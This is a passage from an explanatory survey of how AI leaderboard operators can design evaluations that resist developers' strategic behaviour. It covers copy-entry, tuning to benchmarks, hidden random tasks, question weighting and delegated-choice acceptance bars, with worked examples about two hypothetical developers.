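2. It calculates an index for each of that developer's versions and picks the highest. The bonus at this step depends on how many tests the developer has received, not on the total for all developers.
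3. It runs the test and updates the records of both the version and the developer.

Any developer or version that hasn't been tested yet goes first. If North enters 100 copies, they now share one developer-level bonus, so North gets about 94 tests in total, the same as with one copy. If North's versions differ, copying a weak one also lowers North's average and uses up tests that could have gone to its best version.

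The researchers prove that H-UCB is replication-proof, meaning that each developer has a strategy that uses no copies and does at least as well as any other, whatever its rivals do. A developer may still lose nothing by copying, so they suggest a tiny registration fee to discourage it. A developer that knows which of its versions is best does best by entering only that one.

Suppose a developer's best version falls short of the best version overall by a gap Δ. Over *T* tests, that developer then adds to the regret no more than about

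$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta} + 4.3\,\Delta$$

The limit on total regret is the sum of these amounts. For North and South with 10,000 tests, it is about 186 satisfied visitors. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of tests and depends on the number of developers, not on how many versions they could have entered.

This low regret depends on developers recognising that copies are useless. In one simulation, three of five developers entered 1,000 copies of each version. The other two, including the best developer, entered ten copies of their best version and 100 of each weak one. H-UCB had trouble finding the best version among so many entries, and its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of tests.

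For such cases the researchers offer a robust version, RH-UCB, which considers only a random sample of each developer's entries and uses more tests to compare developers. Its regret grows in proportion to √*T* ln *T* instead of ln *T*, which is 100 times as much at 10,000 tests, ignoring constants. The result also requires that the best version make up at least some fixed share of each copier's entries.

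H-UCB has another drawback for buyers, because a developer that enters only its best version leaves out cheaper or experimental ones that some buyers might prefer. You-Rank-We-Rank instead lets a developer list every distinct version without harming its top entry.

### When developers are unsure of their own versions

A developer may not know which of its versions visitors will like most. In *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents*, Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi (2025) assume that the developer knows only how quality varies among its versions. They prove that H-UCB is then no longer always replication-proof. UCB1 can reward copying even with only one developer.

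Suppose North has two versions, and each is equally likely to satisfy every visitor or none. North copies one of them without knowing whether it is good. If both versions are good or both are bad, the copy makes no difference. If one is good and one is bad, UCB1 produces these numbers of dissatisfied visitors:

| North's entries | After 7 tests | After 9 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One good, one bad | 2 | 2 |
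| Two copies of the good version, one bad | 1 | 1 |
| One good, two copies of the bad version | 2 | 4 |
| Average if North copies one at random | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With seven tests, the copy helps North on average because it delays UCB1 from retesting a bad version, but with nine tests it hurts North. The example disproves the general guarantee, but it doesn't show that copying usually helps. To exploit this weakness, North would need to know roughly when testing will stop.

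The researchers' solution is an "explore-then-commit" algorithm, which tests every entry a fixed number of times and then uses only the one with the best average. If the first stage is long enough, the algorithm almost always finds the best version, so a copy cannot improve the final choice and only adds tests of a version that may be bad.

With several developers, the algorithm works at two levels:

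1. It gives each developer the same number of tests. Within that allowance, it tests each entry equally often and then commits to the best.
2. It selects the developer with the highest average over the whole allowance.
3. It discards its records on that developer's versions and explores them again from the beginning.
4. It commits to the best version for all remaining tests.

The restart in step 3 turns the rest of the process into the one-developer problem, for which the researchers have already shown that copying doesn't help the developer. Each developer then does best by entering every distinct version once. Developers who are unsure which version is best do better this way than by entering only their favourite, and the evaluator can find good versions that their developer had underrated.

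The cost is a very long first stage. In the proof, the number of tests per entry is

$$m = \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,L\ln(2T)$$

where *L* is the largest number of distinct versions any developer has and Δ is the smallest possible gap in quality. With three versions, a minimum gap of 10 percentage points and 10,000 tests in total, each entry would need about 5,900 tests, so the budget would run out before the algorithm had explored even one developer's versions. With a million tests and ten developers, the first step would take about 26% of them. Leading models on Arena are much closer than 10 percentage points, so they would need far more.

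Regret grows in proportion to √(*T* ln *T*), much faster than under H-UCB with fully informed developers. The proof also assumes that the evaluator knows the minimum gap, though the researchers describe ways to relax this assumption when there are enough tests. It requires all of a developer's versions to come from the same distribution of quality, which poorly describes a company with one polished flagship and several experimental versions.

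### What the models leave out

Bandit models fit a service that wants to show visitors the best product. A leaderboard also needs accurate scores for weaker models, so testing one is not always a loss. High regret is therefore a weaker objection to choosing developers at random. In the example with ten developers and 60,000 places, each developer would receive 6,000 however many versions it entered. North's five versions would get 1,200 each, with a standard error of 10 points instead of the 4.5 for a single version with all 6,000. North's extra entries would not take places from other developers, but buyers interested in North's versions would get less precise scores.

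These models also score one version at a time, whereas an Arena vote depends on the opponent too. An evaluator could still choose a developer first for each place in a battle, but the proofs for H-UCB and explore-then-commit do not cover that case.

Like You-Rank-We-Rank, both bandit models assume that developers enter all their versions before testing begins. Shin and colleagues warn that if entries can arrive later, a developer could remove a version and register it again as new. An evaluator that shows new models more often would reward this, unless it kept the old record or counted the new tests against the same developer's allowance.

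The evaluator must also know who owns each version. If North posed as three firms, H-UCB would give each its own bonus, and North would receive about 280 tests instead of 94. Shin and colleagues argue that inventing a participant is harder than copying an entry, because registration can require proof of identity or a bank account. Those requirements may stop an individual from using many accounts, but a large company can set up real subsidiaries with their own bank accounts. Economists have designed "sybil-proof" mechanisms, which guard against false identities, for other settings such as referral schemes, but neither bandit paper provides one for dividing tests.

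## Versions tuned to the test

Besides choosing among its existing versions, a developer can build one for a particular test. If a benchmark consists of multiple-choice science questions, North can train its chatbot on thousands of similar questions before submitting it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task and doesn't regard it as malpractice, unlike training on the test's own questions. But it makes scores hard to compare, because a model can beat an equally capable rival just by having been trained more on that kind of question.

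Training for one test often does little for other tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports six experiments, in each of which researchers trained a model on one type of coding task, such as repairing faulty code. All six models improved on their training task. The researchers also tested each model on three other coding benchmarks. Results got worse in 13 of the 18 comparisons and better in five.

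### Tuning as a game

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse what developers do when they can tune to a benchmark. The evaluator first announces how it will test. Each developer then decides how much effort *e* to spend on tuning, and a model of latent quality *θ* gets the score *v*(*θ*, *e*). The developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its tuning:

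$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

Tuning raises the score but not the latent quality. The developers know how good each other's models are, and the evaluator doesn't. Chen and colleagues also make four assumptions about tuning:

- With equal tuning, a better model scores higher.
- Extra tuning helps less and less, and the score approaches a ceiling.
- To climb from one score to a higher one, a better model needs no more extra tuning than a worse one.
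- Each further unit of tuning costs at least as much as the one before.

Suppose North's model is better, but South has tuned its own model to score 85 while North's scores 82. This ranking cannot last. South could save money by tuning less and scoring 82, so if it prefers to stay at 85, the higher rank must be worth at least that saving. North's better model needs no more extra tuning than South's to go from 82 to just above 85, so North could overtake South for no more than South would save. Overtaking is therefore worth the cost for North too.

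So if no developer wants to change its tuning, the ranking must be correct. Chen and colleagues also show that, in that case, none of them tunes at all. The developer in last place gains nothing from tuning that leaves it last, so it stops. The developer above it can then stop without losing its place, and so on up the table.

### When tuning never settles

A table without any tuning is stable only if no developer can profit by overtaking the one just above it. The condition for the developer in place *r* is

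$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) \;\ge\; R_{r-1} - R_r$$

where the left side is the cost of just enough tuning to overtake and the right side is what the higher place adds. If this fails for even one pair of neighbours, no stable outcome exists.

For example, suppose first place is worth $6 million more than second, and each extra point of score costs $1 million in tuning. Without tuning, North scores 80 and South 78. South spends just over $2 million to take first place. North tunes in response, South tunes more, and the scores rise until North reaches 84. South would then have to spend more than $6 million to pass North, so it stops tuning. North is now paying for 4 points it doesn't need, so it stops too, and South can again take first place for just over $2 million.

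*Leaderboard Incentives* says in its abstract that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, but its theorem applies only if, for at least one pair of neighbouring developers, the reward for overtaking exceeds the effort required. If the effort outweighs the reward for every pair, an ordinary benchmark already has a stable and correct ranking.

The theorem also covers only pure strategies, in which each developer picks a definite amount of tuning. The example does have an equilibrium if developers can pick at random. In it, each developer leaves its model untuned a third of the time. Otherwise North adds between 0 and 4 points and South between 2 and 6, with every amount in the range equally likely. Neither can do better on average by changing its own plan, but South, which has the worse model, finishes first 44% of the time. The result that a stable ranking is correct therefore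 doesn't extend to random strategies.

Overtaking is more tempting when scores are close together or when one place is worth much more than the next. Chen and colleagues mention benchmarks on which all the leading models do well, and very hard ones on which they all do badly. A prize for first place alone concentrates the incentive at the top, while rewards that decline gently from rank to rank weaken it. (One passage in the paper blames flat rewards for the arms race, but the theorem implies the opposite.)

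If rewards depend on how often a model wins rather than on its rank, passing a rival brings no sudden jump in reward. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study developers who want a high average win rate. They prove that a stable outcome in pure strategies exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough. The developers in their model invest in real abilities, such as coding or mathematics, so a stable outcome can still involve heavy investment.

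Raman and colleagues also find, in data from Arena and the model marketplace OpenRouter, that the leading models are increasingly close in performance. Smaller gaps make it easier to move up a place, so if buyers and investors do reward rank, the arms race that Chen and colleagues describe becomes more likely.

### How tune-before-test works

Under tune-before-test, the evaluator gives every submitted model the same task-specific training before scoring it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) proposed the method in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* because benchmarks often rank models differently. In a post on the research, Zhang (2026) reports an average rank correlation (Kendall's *τ*) of 0.52 between benchmarks, across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. This means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50% for random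 rankings. The rankings were more similar across benchmarks after every model had received the same training.

Chen and colleagues show that the method also changes developers' incentives. If the evaluator adds Δ units of tuning, a developer that has already done *e* units ends up with *e* + Δ. This common training gives unprepared models the easy gains that a developer could otherwise have gotten from its own tuning, so any further gain requires much more effort.

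In the example with North and South, suppose that common training raises their scores to 90 and 89, and that each further point now costs $8 million. The scores are closer than before, but South would have to spend over $8 million to win $6 million, so it does not tune its model. North has no reason to tune either, and the ranking is correct.

Chen and colleagues prove that increasing the amount of common training never lowers a developer's cost of overtaking a rival. Once there is enough common training to deter every developer from tuning, the only stable outcome in pure strategies is that no developer tunes. The evaluator pays for the common training, so it wants the smallest amount that achieves this.

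To estimate that amount, the researchers assume that a model's score, on a suitable scale, rises with the logarithm of its training. The required number of training steps is then roughly

$$\Delta^{*} \approx \left(\frac{\rho}{e^{\text{req}}(0)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here *ρ* is the value of the higher place, measured as the number of training steps a developer would be willing to run to get it. The denominator is the number of steps needed to overtake without common training. The exponent *γ* compares how fast the two models learn, and is below 1 if the better model learns faster.

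In the paper's example, the weaker model needs 13.7 steps to catch up, *γ* is 0.33, and a developer would train for up to 1,000 steps to gain the higher place. Dividing 1,000 by 13.7 gives about 73, and 73 to the power of 0.33 is about 4, so four steps of common training would deter that developer.

The researchers estimated 13.7 and 0.33 from experiments but chose 1,000 for illustration. The table shows how much the answer depends on that value and on *γ*.

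| Value of the higher place | *γ* = 0.33 | *γ* = 0.8 | *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4 | 31 | 73 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 40 | 7,800 | 73,000 |

The 0.33 comes from models of very different sizes. Two models near the top of a leaderboard probably learn at similar rates, which would put *γ* close to 1 and require much more of the common training.

### Evidence from Qwen2.5

Chen and colleagues tested their assumptions on five models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used size as a stand-in for latent quality and assumed that all five had received similar preparation. They then trained each model on each of nine benchmarks for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each.

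On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the larger models scored higher throughout and every model's gains tapered off. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results and calculated how much extra training would change the ranking:

| Common training | Smallest extra training that changes the ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 18 steps |
| 3,000 steps | 384,668 steps |

In one intermediate case, the 14-billion-parameter model scores 91.0% after 500 steps of common training, and the 7-billion-parameter model would need another 5,890 steps to match it.

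The figure of 18 steps is within the range the researchers tested, but 384,668 is an extrapolation to about 128 times the length of their longest training run. A small error in the fitted curve could greatly change the larger figure, or the smaller model might never catch up. The experiment does support the general pattern that the first few steps matter most and later gains are harder to get.

Even 384,668 steps may not cost enough to deter a company. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters at about $0.0002 per example. At that price, 384,668 steps of eight examples each would cost around $600, and the 1,000 steps in the earlier example would cost $1.60. Larger models cost more to train, and a developer would eventually run out of good examples. Still, a high place on a well-known leaderboard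 could be worth far more than these sums. Tune-before-test is therefore more convincing if extra training stops helping than if it only becomes more expensive.

On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, extra training did not let a smaller model catch up with a larger one. The researchers' theory therefore implies that developers would have no reason to tune for HellaSwag, even without common training. They argue that real competing models are closer in quality than these five, so developers would have a reason to tune for it in practice.

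The experiment measures how models respond to training. It doesn't measure how companies respond to rules, and no developer has yet had to decide whether to tune for a major leaderboard that uses tune-before-test.

### What common training requires

An evaluator normally needs a model's parameters to train it, and companies with proprietary models rarely share them. If a company sells fine-tuning as a service, the evaluator could use that instead, but would depend on the company's software and could not easily check that every model had received the same training.

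An evaluator can adapt prompts without access to a model's parameters. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) searched for the best prompt for each model before comparing them, which changed which model came first on some tasks. On one set of questions about help documents, the best score rose by 6.9%. On another task the search made little difference, and it sometimes lowered a model's score. Better prompts could remove the advantage of a developer that had tuned its model to a benchmark's usual wording. But Chen and colleagues' proofs concern training, and nobody has shown that prompt optimization deters tuning in the same way.

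Common training also takes a lot of work. An evaluator that compares 61 models on 24 benchmarks, as Zhang and colleagues did, needs 1,464 training runs. It also needs suitable training examples for each benchmark. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the AIME mathematics competition has no official training set. MMLU tests general knowledge, but its training data consists largely of reading-comprehension questions.

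The choice of training examples can change the result. Wang and Heckel trained the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source. An evaluator could therefore favour one developer, even without meaning to, by choosing examples that suit its model.

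Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. They first train the model on that example to teach it the format. They then have it answer each benchmark question many times and train it to give its most common answer, without showing it the correct one. Changing the example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one percentage point. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same.

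They used this method to compare a mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions scored 27 percentage points higher on average before common training, but the gap almost disappeared afterwards, which suggests that most of it had come from familiarity with the task. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its lead. Common training can remove the advantage of familiarity with the task while leaving some real improvements visible.

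Developers might also adapt to tune-before-test. Chen and colleagues assume that a developer's tuning and the evaluator's are interchangeable, so only the total amount of tuning matters. But North could tune on better data than the evaluator uses, or pick the version that improves most under the evaluator's training. It would then be choosing a version to suit the new test instead of the old one.

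### Whether users want tuned performance

Common training shows what a model could do after adaptation, which is useful to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records. But a person who types a question into a chatbot gets the model as the developer released it. Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction and say that ordinary testing remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

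Suppose North has taught its model to follow instructions in many formats, while South's equally knowledgeable model often misunderstands them. If an evaluator gives both models the same training before a benchmark, they may score equally, although North's product is better for someone who will never train it. Some of what an evaluator removes as test preparation may be work that users value.

An evaluator can report both the tuned and untuned scores. Buyers could infer from a large gap that much of a model's performance depends on preparation for that kind of task. But if investors and customers look only at the untuned score, developers will keep tuning for it.

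Tune-before-test is also hard to apply to Arena. Arena's operators would have to decide which visitor preferences to train into every model, and visitors would then be judging versions that no developer sells.

### Which contestants game a test

In Chen and colleagues' game, developers can spend effort only on tuning, but real developers can also try to build a better model. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, April 2026) studies how contestants divide their effort between the two. A September version of the paper is titled *Performance Manipulation*.

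Creative effort, such as designing a new algorithm, produces the improvements the organiser wants, and skilled contestants achieve more with it. Mechanistic effort, such as trying hundreds of standard settings, raises the score equally well for everyone. The organiser sees only the final score. Each contestant knows its own skill but not its rivals', and gains from a better score as well as from any prize.

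Qiu and colleagues compare what a contestant does in the contest with what it would do without rivals or prizes. They call it benchmark hacking if the contest increases mechanistic effort but not creative effort.

Suppose successive hours of mechanistic work add 3, 2 and 1 points to any team's score. Successive hours of creative work add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to a strong team's score, but a weak team's first creative hour adds only 1 point, and later ones add less. Without a contest, an hour is worth working if it adds at least 2.5 points. A contest prize makes points more valuable, so an hour is then worth working if it adds at least 1.5.

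| | Mechanistic hours | Creative hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weak team, no contest | 1 | 0 |
| Weak team, contest | 2 | 0 |
| Strong team, no contest | 1 | 3 |
| Strong team, contest | 2 | 4 |

Only the weak team is hacking the benchmark by this definition, because all of its extra work is mechanistic, while the strong team also does more creative work. Qiu and colleagues prove more generally that contestants below some level of skill hack the benchmark and the most skilled do not. But the strong team in the example adds just as much mechanistic work as the weak one, so the theorem doesn't imply that a leading developer's score is free of test-specific tuning.

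Qiu and colleagues recommend prizes that favour the top ranks more strongly. If the prize is large enough to make an hour that adds 1 point worthwhile, the weak team works three mechanistic hours and one creative one. It no longer counts as a hacker, although it does more mechanistic work than before. In Chen and colleagues' game, by contrast, larger differences in reward between ranks encourage more tuning, because developers have no creative work to do instead. Whether steep rewards help therefore depends on how much developers can improve their models in ways that matter. Leaderboard operators usually have little control over how steep the rewards are, because customers and investors provide most of them.

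The September version adds that AI tools can make mechanistic effort so productive that even skilled contestants stop doing creative work. All contestants then have the same expected score, so the scores no longer show who is more skilled.

To test the model, the researchers examined about 1,500 programs from 28 contests on the website Kaggle between 2010 and 2021. They used a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each program. Participants whom Kaggle classed as experts used about 50% more creative techniques than the others, but about the same number of mechanistic ones.

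This fits the assumption that skill matters mainly for creative work, but it is not direct evidence of benchmark hacking, because the researchers could not see what the same people would have done without a contest. The programs also came from the roughly 3% of entries with public code. Kaggle bases its expert rating on the popularity of a person's shared code, so the rating may partly reflect a taste for creative solutions.

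### Hidden and random tests

Kaggle limits tuning by hiding part of the test. During a contest, participants see their scores on about 70% of the test data, and Kaggle uses the remaining 30% for the final ranking. This makes it harder to fit a model to particular questions, but participants still know what kind of task to expect.

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Strategic Evaluation* what happens if the evaluator keeps the tasks secret. In their model, a developer really gets better at whatever it trains for, and the harm comes from neglecting abilities that users need but the evaluator doesn't test.

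They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society if it omits some tasks that matter. A developer that knows the set has no reason to work on anything else, and the omitted tasks may be the most important ones.

Their remedy is to draw one task at random after the developer submits its model, and to use the score on that task as the whole result. Because the developer doesn't know which task will be drawn, it does best to maximise its average score over the possible tasks, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

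Suppose users care equally about coding and law, and North has 100 units of training effort to divide between them. Its score on each subject is 10 times the square root of the effort it puts into that subject. The table shows what North does under different expectations.

| What North expects | Coding score | Law score | Average for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding test for certain | 100 | 0 | 50 |
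| Coding with 80% probability, law with 20% | 97 | 24 | 61 |
| Coding and law equally likely | 71 | 71 | 71 |

The method can work even if the evaluator has only a coding test. If North thinks a law test is equally likely, it will still train for both. An evaluator can therefore encourage work on abilities it cannot measure, as long as developers believe it might measure them. If North correctly guesses there is no law test, the benefit disappears.

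Truong and colleagues set a limit on how much users lose when the developer's expectations differ from what matters to society:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 4B \cdot \text{TV}(\mu, \tilde{\pi})$$

Here *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of tasks. In the second row of the table, *B* is 100 and TV is 0.3, so the limit is 120 points, while the true loss is about 10. Since the loss can never exceed *B*, the formula is informative only when TV is below 0.25. It shows that a developer's accurate expectations lead to good results, but it gives no useful guarantee if they are far off.

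### Noisy scores and leaked information

A score based on one random task is too noisy for most rankings. Using *k* tasks reduces the noise, but developers also learn more about what the evaluator tests. After several rounds, they can work out which tasks are likely to appear and concentrate on those.

The table assumes that there are 400 possible tasks and that a model's scores across them have a standard deviation of 20 points. The last column shows when Truong and colleagues' limit on the resulting loss reaches *B* and no longer guarantees anything.

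| Tasks per round | Standard deviation of the score | Rounds until the guarantee lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 134 |
| 4 | 10 points | 34 |
| 25 | 4 points | 6 |

A weekly leaderboard with 25 tasks per round would thus lose its guarantee in six weeks. After that, the theorem would no longer rule out that developers had learned to exploit the leaderboard, though they might not have.

The evaluator can counter the leak by continually adding tasks it had overlooked, for example after users report failures its tests did not predict. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind is not enough, because developers can still learn which kinds to expect. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds using data from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. The evaluator's tests initially covered only four of eight underlying skills. Without corrections, the developer's training became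 steadily less useful to society, and this happened faster when each round revealed more tasks. With corrections, the problem peaked and then shrank.

Finding and adding tasks may be slow. The researchers note that HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

Truong and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but the result depends on the units of the score. Suppose there are 400 possible tasks, the evaluator corrects 10% of its selection each round, and the standard deviation is 20 points out of 100. The formula gives between one and two tasks if the standard deviation is written as 0.2, and as many tasks as possible if it is written as 20. The units matter because the formula adds the variance of the score, which depends on the scale, to a measure of lost usefulness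 that doesn't. Before using the formula, an evaluator has to decide how much harm a noisy ranking does compared with a narrow product.

Random tasks can also increase the benefit of entering several copies of a model. If each copy faces its own random task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of three identical copies scores 17 points too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this by giving every entry the same tasks in each round, so that easy tasks help all the copies equally.

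Keeping a test secret is difficult when the model runs on its developer's computers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer, which can record them. The conversation data that Arena shares also helps developers learn what visitors tend to ask.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether an evaluator's questions are sound and whether they favour a paying customer. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* recommends keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does this with the SAT, a US university entrance exam. But the more precisely an evaluator describes its test, the more easily developers can predict the tasks, which reduces the benefit of random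 selection.

### Weighting questions by how developers respond

An evaluator can also influence developers through the weight it gives each question. Most benchmarks take a simple average, which gives a developer equal credit for every question whatever its value to users. Haupt and colleagues work out better weights for an evaluator that anticipates how a developer will respond. For a single question, the best weight is

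$$v^{*} = \frac{x}{x + rs}\,w$$

where *w* is the value to society of a better score, *x* is how easily effort improves that score, *s* is the random variation in the result, and *r* is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. Suppose two questions have the same value, *w* = 1. If *x* is 4 and *rs* is 1, the weight is 0.8. If *x* is 1 and *rs* is 4, the weight is 0.2, because rewarding that question would expose the developer to a lot of risk for little improvement.

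The researchers estimated these factors for OLMES, a standard collection of benchmarks. Fine-tuning on examples was the most efficient way to improve on about half the questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, was most efficient for a third, and more general pretraining for only 14%. They conclude that a simple average steers developers towards abilities that fine-tuning can improve. These estimates come from small models, and the researchers based social value on what workers want AI to do, which they acknowledge is only one possible standard.

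The formula also assumes that a higher score on a question is a real benefit proportional to *w*. If North can raise its score by drilling that type of question, the score will look easy to improve and the formula will give the question more weight. Before using such weights, an evaluator would need to check whether training that raises the score also helps on related tasks, and lower *w* for questions where it doesn't.

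## Choosing between versions that suit users and versions that suit the developer

Even a perfectly accurate test scores only the version a developer submits. The developer may have another version that users would prefer, but hold it back because it costs more to run, keeps people chatting for less time or sells fewer subscriptions.

Suppose North has two finished versions of its chatbot. The first is worth 8 to users and 3 to North, and the second is worth 5 to users and 9 to North. If the evaluator approves any version that benefits users, North submits the second. The evaluator correctly measures its value to users as 5, but nobody outside North learns that the first version would have been worth 8 to users.

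### Accepting or rejecting a submission

Economists call this problem delegated choice. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a decision maker who can check the project an agent chooses but doesn't know which other projects were available. The decision maker's basic tool is a rule, fixed in advance, about which projects it will accept.

The working paper of the same title, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), starts with company mergers. If a regulator approves every merger whose total benefits exceed its costs, a company will propose the most profitable one that passes. A stricter regulator could also require that consumers are no worse off, which might force the company to propose a less profitable merger with larger total benefits. But if the more profitable merger was the only one possible, the stricter rule blocks a merger whose benefits exceed its costs.

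The evaluator faces the same trade-off with North. If it accepts only versions worth at least 6 to users, North has to submit the version worth 8 when it has one. But if North has only the version worth 5, users get nothing. If *p* is the chance that North has the version worth 8, users get 8*p* on average with this minimum and 5 without it, so the minimum is worthwhile if *p* is above 62.5%.

The evaluator also has to commit to the bar before North chooses. Once North has submitted the version worth 5, approving it is better for users than rejecting it. If North expects the evaluator to approve it for that reason, North will submit that version every time.

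Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule rejects some projects that would benefit the decision maker. To see why, suppose the evaluator accepts every version worth more than zero to users, and then raises that threshold slightly. The versions it now rejects were worth almost nothing, so users lose very little. But some of the developers who would have submitted them have another version that is much better for users, and will now submit that one.

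If the evaluator cares only about users and can observe the developer's profit, the best rule sets a higher bar for more profitable versions. Under some further conditions, the evaluator should also accept a smaller share of possible versions when the developer has more to choose from.

An evaluator that knows North's profits could also use a lottery. If the evaluator approved the version worth 5 slightly less than a third of the time, North would expect to earn slightly less than 3 from submitting it, so North would submit the better version if it had one. If North had no better version, users would still sometimes get the version worth 5. In this example the lottery is better for users than a fixed bar, but a regulator would find it hard to justify approving one application and rejecting an identical one.

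### A simple bar secures half the value

Suppose a developer draws *n* versions independently from the same distribution and submits one, which the evaluator accepts or rejects. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) prove that the evaluator can always set a minimum user value for acceptance that gives users, on average, at least half the value they would get if the evaluator saw all *n* versions and picked the best one for them. This holds however strongly the developer's interests conflict with those of users.

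The proof uses a result from probability theory called the prophet inequality. A gambler sees a series of random prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each one before seeing the next. A prophet sees all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. According to the inequality, a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold wins, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

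The two problems match when North's versions are ordered from most to least profitable. North submits the first version that clears the evaluator's bar, just as the gambler takes the first prize that clears the gambler's bar. The prophet corresponds to an evaluator that sees everything.

For the proof, let *X*<sub>i</sub> be the value of version *i* to users and *X*\* the value of the best version. Set the bar *θ* so that *X*\* clears it exactly half the time. Write (*X*<sub>i</sub> − *θ*)<sup>+</sup> for the amount by which version *i* exceeds the bar, or zero if it falls short. The best version can't be worth more than the bar plus all of these excesses together, so

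$$E[X^*] \;\le\; \theta + \sum_i E[(X_i-\theta)^+]$$

Now consider what users get. Half the time at least one version clears the bar, which gives users at least *θ*, so this part is worth *θ*/2 on average. Users also get the excess of whichever version North submits. If version *i* is the only one above the bar, North has to submit it. The chance that no other version clears the bar is at least one half, and it doesn't depend on how good version *i* is. Therefore

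$$E[\text{value to users}] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i E[(X_i-\theta)^+]$$

The right-hand side is half of the upper limit on *E*[*X*\*], which completes the proof. (If a version can land exactly on the bar, the evaluator may also have to decide whether a tie passes.)

The guarantee covers the worst case, so the bar in the proof is often not the best one. Suppose North has three versions, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to users, and always prefers the one worth least to them. An evaluator that saw all three would pick the best one, which would be worth 7.5 to users on average.

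| Bar | Chance that a version passes | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5 |
| 5.5 | 83% | 6.1 |
| 7.94 (the bar in the proof) | 50% | 4.4 |

With the bar used in the proof, users get more than half of 7.5, but half the time they get no new product. A lower bar would be better here, and an evaluator that knows how user value varies can calculate it.

In other cases, no rule can get users much more than half of what they would get if the evaluator saw every version. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) gives an example with two versions. With the example's variable set to 1%, the developer's favourite is always worth 1 to users, while the other is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and almost nothing otherwise. An evaluator that saw both could pick the better one, which would get users 1.99 on average. When the developer chooses which version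 to submit, a rule that accepts the favourite gets users only 1, because the developer always submits it. A rule that rejects the favourite gets them about 1.01.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg obtain stronger guarantees by assuming more. If a version's value to users is unrelated to its value to the developer, and both vary continuously, requiring a minimum user value secures at least 63%. If the evaluator can also see the developer's profit and requires more user value from more profitable versions, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of versions grows.

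For the basic result, the evaluator needs to know how user value varies and how many versions the developer has, but not the developer's profits. Suppose it sets a bar of 7.94 because it thinks North has three versions, when North has only one. That version has a 21% chance of passing, and users get about 1.9 on average instead of the 5 they would get with no bar. A record of how many versions a developer built would help the evaluator set a sensible bar, even if its test had no random error.

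The evaluator may also need to encourage developers to look for good versions. In a second model by Kleinberg and Kleinberg, everyone knows the possible versions, but the developer must incur a cost to find out whether each one works. The evaluator adjusts each version's value to users by subtracting this cost divided by the chance of success. For example, a version worth 8 to users that costs 1 to try and works half the time counts as 8 − 1/0.5 = 6. Accepting only versions whose adjusted value clears a set bar again secures at least half of the best possible result, net of costs. In a model where an agent chooses how hard to search for projects, Armstrong and Vickers find that it can even make sense to accept some that harm the decision maker, because the prospect of approval gives the agent a reason to keep searching.

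### When a rival makes the developer submit its better version

A rival can have the same effect as a bar. Suppose South submits a chatbot worth 7 to users, the evaluator picks whichever submission is better for users, and the losing developer earns nothing. North would lose with its version worth 5, so it submits its version worth 8 and earns 3. Without a rival, it would have earned 9.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for developers that know all of each other's versions. In any equilibrium, users get at least the value of the second-best developer's best version. In the example, that guarantees users 7, and they get 8. If North also had a version worth 7.5 to users and 6 to itself, it would submit that one, because it only has to beat South.

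The guarantee is weak if one developer is far ahead. If South's best version is worth 4, North can submit its version worth 5 and still win. Competition also depends on losers taking part. South earns nothing by entering, so even a small entry cost would keep it out if it expected North to submit its better version.

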